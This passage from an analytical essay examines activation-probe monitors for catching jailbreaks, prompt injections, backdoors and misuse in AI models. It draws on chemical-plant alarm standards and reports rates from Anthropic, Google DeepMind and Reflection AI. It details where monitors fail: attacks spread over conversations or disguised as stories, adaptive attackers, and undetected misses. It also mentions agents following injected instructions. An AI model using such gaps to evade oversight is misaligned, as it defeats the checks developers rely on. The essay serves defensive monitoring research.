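| Model | Best layer in early third | Best layer in middle third | Best layer in late third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 5 | 9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0 | 3 | 11 |
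| Qwen2.5-14B | 0 | 4 | 10 |

The best layer was in the last third in 34 of the 56 cases (61%). A rule that treated late disturbances as backdoors would also misclassify many prompt injections. On three of the four models, the largest shift came in a late layer when the instruction was injected into a programming question, while for emails it came in a middle layer on three of the four. The depth therefore depended on the surrounding text as well as on the attack. The shift from harmful requests with no jailbreak also peaked in the middle layers, so the rule would label them prompt injections.

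Part of the pattern may come from how the researchers measured it. In their detailed results, they rank layers by AUROC for backdoors but by the size of the shift for jailbreaks and injections. A layer can have a large average shift and still separate the two groups poorly if its scores vary a lot.

Studies of jailbreaks also disagree about where the change begins. *Shaping the Safety Boundaries* (2024) found that it started in the low layers and persisted through the rest of the model, whereas earlier studies it cites placed the origin in middle or deep layers. A disturbance that persists resembles the lost feed in the chemical plant, which eventually affected almost every variable. The layer with the largest deviation may therefore not be where the fault began.

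These depths are averages over groups of prompts that the researchers had already labelled. The LCF paper does not test whether the layer profile of a single alarm can identify the kind of attack. Such a test would measure how often one kind of attack is mistaken for another, using attacks that were not used to define the bands. An operator who mistook a prompt injection for a backdoor might withdraw a sound model, while one who mistook a backdoor for a prompt injection would leave a compromised model running.

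Features do not always identify the fault either. In Dupre la Tour and Mossing's two cases, the same feature ranked first by attribution. They call it the "provocative" feature because it is associated with outrage and extreme political argument. Steering with it increased broad misalignment by 53% and undue agreement with users by 40%, more than any other feature they tested. Since steering with it strongly affected both faults, an engineer who found it active could not tell from that which of the two had occurred.

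## Evidence from deployed systems

Several AI companies monitor their models' activations to catch misuse in real traffic, or have tested monitors for that purpose. Almost all of that traffic is harmless, so even a false alarm rate that looks low in the laboratory can produce so many false alarms that the real ones are hard to find. Chemical plants had the same problem earlier, and their engineers settled on a rough figure for how many alarms one operator can handle.

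### The operator's alarm load

Once plants moved to computer control, adding an alarm cost almost nothing, and operators ended up with more alarms than they could read. Two documents now guide how plants manage them: EEMUA 191, a guide from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, and ISA 18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation. Both define an alarm as a signal the operator must respond to. If engineers can't say what the operator should do about an alarm, they should remove it.

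The two documents use much the same benchmark. One alarm every ten minutes, or about 150 a day, is very likely to be acceptable for one operating position, meaning a control desk staffed around the clock. ISA 18.2 puts the maximum manageable rate for such a position at about twice that.

Suppose a language-model service handles a million request-and-reply exchanges a day, 100 of which are attacks. A monitor that detects 90% of attacks raises 90 real alarms. The number of false alarms depends on its false alarm rate.

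| False alarm rate | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real | Positions needed at 150 alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 150,000 | 0.06% | 1,000 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.9% | 67 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 8% | 7 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 47% | 1.3 |

The anomaly score that researchers tested on planted backdoors and jailbreaks belongs near the first row. Catching more attacks would hardly help, since catching all 100 would add only ten real alarms. For half of the alarms to be real, the monitor would have to flag no more than about one in 11,000 harmless exchanges.

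The figure of 100 attacks a day is an assumption. With 1,000 attacks a day, the share of alarms that are real would rise from 8% to 47% at a 0.1% false alarm rate. The staffing column is also rough, because reading a flagged conversation may take more or less time than handling a plant alarm. A company can avoid these reviews by automatically refusing flagged requests, but then each false alarm leaves a user without an answer.

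### Anthropic's probe on live traffic

Published alarm rates from live traffic are scarce. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, give one for a system that protects Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It works in two stages:

1. A linear probe reads the activations of every layer at each token. The system smooths the probe's scores with an exponential moving average, the same formula as a plant's EWMA chart, so one odd token is unlikely to raise an alarm.
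2. If the smoothed score passes a limit, a second classifier reads the text. This is a fine-tuned copy of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's.

The first stage adds almost no computation. In earlier work at Anthropic, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model (*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*).

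Anthropic ran the two-stage system on production traffic throughout December 2025 as a shadow deployment, meaning the system scored live requests without acting on them. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the full system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal.

The 0.05% is a refusal rate and includes any attacks that the system correctly flagged. False alarms therefore made up at most one in 2,000 queries. The rate doesn't measure how many attacks got through.

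A second figure in the paper, 0.1%, is a benchmark setting. To compare classifiers fairly, the researchers set each one's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of the real chatbot conversations in WildChat, a public dataset. The next table compares four generations of the system. Its third column counts attacks in which hired testers got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

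| System | Computing cost | Successful attacks per 1,000 attempts | Refusals in production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and replies | 100% | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5% | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The probe's clearest benefit is that it cuts the two-stage system's compute to an eighth. The paper compares the 0.05% refusal rate with 0.38% for a system Anthropic described in 2025, but most of that improvement came before the probe was added, and the version without a probe refused slightly less often.

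The lower rate of successful attacks is also uncertain because it is based on a single success in about 198,000 attempts. At the previous system's rate, the expected number of successes would have been only 1.7. However, in more than 1,700 hours of testing, no tester found a universal jailbreak, which is a single method that extracts detailed answers to all eight questions.

### What a second stage needs

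A second stage reduces false alarms by clearing harmless exchanges that the first stage has flagged. If the first stage flags a share *a* of harmless exchanges, and the second stage also flags a share *b*′ of those, then

false alarm rate of the pair = a × b′.

The second stage's ordinary false alarm rate, *b*, can be used in place of *b*′ only if the two stages make their mistakes independently on harmless exchanges. Both stages may flag the same harmless exchanges, such as a chemistry student's question about toxic gases, in which case *b*′ is larger than *b*.

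If two stages each have a 1% false alarm rate and detect 95% of attacks independently of each other, both will flag about 90% of attacks (0.95 × 0.95).

| Share of the first stage's false alarms that the second repeats | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 100 | 47% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 8% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 1.8% |
| 100% (same mistakes) | 10,000 | 0.9% |

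Two mediocre monitors run in sequence do as well as a single monitor with a false alarm rate of 0.01%, provided their mistakes are independent. If they always make the same mistakes, the second monitor removes no false alarms. The second monitor also cannot catch an attack that the first one misses, so the first needs a low threshold for raising an alarm.

If an attack is caught only when both stages flag it, and each stage detects 95% of attacks, the pair catches 95% when both detect the same attacks but about 90% when their detections are independent. An engineer therefore wants two monitors that detect the same attacks but raise false alarms on different harmless requests.

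Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores were less correlated with a text classifier's than two text classifiers' scores were with each other. This helps explain why averaging a probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone. But they measured the correlation on jailbreak attempts, so we can't tell from it whether both wrongly flag the same harmless requests. The live trial is better evidence on that point because it measured the result directly, without assuming that their errors are independent. The second stage confirmed about 500 of every 55,000 escalated exchanges, or 0.9%.

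Other companies use similar arrangements. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as "Layer 0" in monitoring the company's internal traffic, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally a human response.

### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, from January 2026, covers the narrower task of detecting requests for cyberattack help in prompts sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The monitor reads only the user's input, not the reply. The researchers trained probes mainly on short prompts, then tested them on much longer prompts, multi-turn conversations and jailbreaks.

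Long prompts were a serious problem for the simplest design, which averages a linear probe's score over all tokens. Suppose a 1,000-token prompt contains a harmful request of ten tokens that score 5 each, and the other 990 tokens score −1 each. The average is −0.94, so the prompt looks harmless. The test prompts were far longer, with the harmless ones averaging more than 900,000 tokens.

Using the highest-scoring token instead avoids this dilution, but each extra token adds another chance of a false alarm. One such probe caught all of the long attacks but also flagged 44% of the long harmless prompts. The researchers chose a compromise that computes a weighted average over each run of ten tokens, using learned weights, and takes the highest average as the score. In the example, that score is 5.

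The table compares this design with two older ones and with Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text.

| | Average over tokens | Weighted average over all tokens | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless prompts flagged** | | | | |
| Ordinary coding | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Security questions | 11.4% | 10.1% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Very long coding prompts | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
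| Security conversations | 8.2% | 3.3% | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| **Attacks missed** | | | | |
| Short prompts | 13.7% | 10.0% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Very long prompts | 99.1% | 87.9% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Conversations | 63.3% | 35.9% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks disguised as stories | 47.6% | 43.4% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The selected probe solves the length problem without training on long prompts, which would have raised training costs 22-fold in the researchers' setup. It still missed a quarter of the attacks spread over a conversation and two-fifths of those that another model had rewritten as stories. Some percentages come from small samples. Those for harmless security conversations are consistent with a test set of 61, so 11.5% is probably seven conversations.

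The researchers allowed for the rarity of attacks when they set the limits. They minimised a weighted sum of error rates in which the false alarm rate on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as the rate of missed attacks, and 25 times as much as the false alarm rate on harmless security questions. Even so, a 0.7% false alarm rate would produce 7,000 false alarms on a million ordinary coding prompts.

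Their remedy is also a second stage, used differently from Anthropic's. They rely on the probe alone when its score is very low or very high, and send the prompts in between to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sending about 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower total error than either monitor alone, though the margins of error were wide. Flash doesn't check prompts with very high probe scores, so it can't correct false alarms among them.

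According to the paper, these findings "directly informed" Google DeepMind's deployment of probes against cyber misuse in public versions of Gemini. The error rates in the table come from test sets, some built from samples of user traffic, and are not alarm rates from the deployed service. The researchers also warn that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the monitor.

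### Reflection AI's monitor on different kinds of traffic

The cyber-misuse monitor that Alfano and colleagues published in November 2026 has been the most thoroughly tested across data sources. Its headline result was detecting 93.1% of harmful chunks at a threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless conversations. When the threshold was tightened to a target of 1%, detection fell to 65.0%. The next table shows results at the same two thresholds for conversations from different sources. Gray Swan and Handshake are outside suppliers of test data, and SWE-chat is a public collection of real coding sessions.

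| Source | Harmful conversations detected, 1% limit / 5% limit | Harmless conversations flagged, 1% limit / 5% limit |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection AI's simulated attacks | 92.1% / 97.8% | 0.2% / 2.5% |
| Data from deployment | 72.7% / 92.5% | 1.3% / 6.9% |
| Gray Swan | 77.0% / 89.8% | 1.8% / 19.3% |
| Handshake | 93.2% / 98.1% | 3.6% / 9.6% |
| SWE-chat | none in the test | 0.09% / 0.56% |

The same limit gave false alarm rates from 0.56% to 19.3%, although the Gray Swan figure has a wide margin of error. A company with mostly ordinary coding traffic would see far fewer false alarms than the 5% target, while one with many customers who are security professionals might see more. The deployment conversations were harder than the simulated ones on both counts. All of these results come from offline tests on recorded conversations labeled by a language model, so none is a live alarm rate.

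Alfano and colleagues also tested whether a probe trained in one environment works in another. They measured this with a version of AUROC that covers only false alarm rates up to 10%, rescaled so that random guessing still scores 0.5. In some of the training data, a language model invented the results of the agent's commands, while in the rest the commands actually ran.

| Training data | Test data | Score | Score with training data like the test data |
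|---|---|---|---|
| Invented command results | Real command results | 0.892 | 0.903 |
| Real command results | Invented command results | 0.948 | 0.947 |
| Conversations by DeepSeek V4.1 | Conversations by Beam | 0.897 | 0.926 |
| Simulated attacks only | Deployment and supplier data | 0.698 | 0.836 |

The first difference could be chance, so cheap simulated environments seem to be good enough for training. In the last row, a probe that scored 0.937 on new simulated attacks scored only 0.698 on deployment and supplier data, which is more worrying for anyone who relies on laboratory data. Including examples from those sources in a training set of about the same size recovered much of the loss and lowered the score on simulated attacks by only 0.007. Every probe read the activations of the same model, Beam, so these tests don't cover transfer to another model.

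The monitor also did well against recorded attacks by an outside automated attacker. Of 15,507 attempts on Beam, 1,282 (8.27%) had succeeded. The probe flagged all but 87 of these by the end of the reply, which would have reduced the success rate to 0.56%. However, the attacker had no feedback from the probe and might have found ways around it with that feedback.

### Alarms per task

A false alarm rate also depends on what the developer counts. Alfano and colleagues count whole conversations because one false alarm can interrupt a harmless session. Gao (2026) calculates in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that a 5% rate per item becomes 40.1% per task if the monitor checks ten items per task and false alarms on them are independent.

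Gao tested monitors on an agent that had just read a tool result containing an injected instruction. The agent attempted each task ten times. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92 across individual attempts, but with its alarm limit set for 5% false alarms per task, it caught none of the 38 tasks in which the agent followed the injection at least once. Two other monitors with limits set for 10% had false alarm rates of 18.7% and 20.0%. Gao had planned for at least 40 tasks in which the agent followed the injection, and therefore considers the test too small to support a firm conclusion.

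Counting by task also means that a developer needs more data to set a limit. To be 95% confident that the false alarm rate is at most α, Gao's method requires at least

m = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − α)

independent harmless tasks. That is 59 tasks for a 5% rate and about 3,000 for 0.1%. In another of Gao's tests only 23 were available, too few even for a 10% rate, so the method set no limit and the monitor raised no alarms.

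### Why developers train on labelled harm

All the probes in Alfano and colleagues' table of representative designs learn from labelled examples. Those from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI learn from labelled examples of harm, and the other four include one from OpenAI. None of these developers reports relying on an anomaly score alone.

High false alarm rates are probably the main reason developers favor probes trained on examples of misuse over anomaly detection. Another reason is that an alarm needs a response, as the plant standards require. When a cyber-misuse probe raises an alarm, a company can refuse the request under its cyber policy. An anomaly score indicates only that the activations are unusual, which may just be because the request is in Swahili. Developers also have less need than plants for methods that work without examples of faults, because they can produce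 examples in bulk. Reflection AI's training set has more than 230,000 harmful chunks.

An anomaly score might still work as a first stage, where false alarms only use computing time. At a 15% false-alarm rate, it would send about 150,000 of every million exchanges to a second monitor, nearly three times as many as Anthropic's probe does. But if the second monitor was trained on labelled examples of harm, it may pass as harmless the unfamiliar faults that the anomaly score was meant to find. The classifier in the MOOD benchmark, for example, caught none of the insecure code that its training data had not included. A general-purpose language model or a person would be better at checking for unfamiliar faults, but would cost more.

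### Missed faults and unpublished figures

All of these detection rates come from attacks that someone had already identified. In a plant, a missed fault usually shows up eventually as a spoiled batch or a broken pump, but when a monitor misses a successful jailbreak, the developer may never find out.

Anthropic's experience with another monitor suggests that such misses happen. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that has Claude write a short safety assessment of a conversation after each of its replies. The method doesn't use activation probes, and since June 2026 it has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified. Its detection rate, 78% at a 1% false alarm rate, is also relative. It covers only conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, so an attack that both missed would not lower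 it.

A developer could look for missed attacks by reviewing a random sample of exchanges that raised no alarm. In the example of a million exchanges a day, the monitor misses ten attacks, about one in every 100,000 exchanges without an alarm. A team that reviewed 10,000 of these exchanges would have roughly a one-in-ten chance of finding at least one missed attack.

The developers also choose what to publish. Company employees wrote the papers on these systems, and outsiders can't check the rates because they lack the traffic and, in most cases, the activations. A company would have little reason to announce that its probe performed badly on live traffic, and it may keep a working probe's limits secret so that attackers can't tune their prompts to stay below them. The published rates also go out of date quickly. Anthropic measured its 0.05% rate on one model in one month, and a limit that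 holds for one model can fail after an update.
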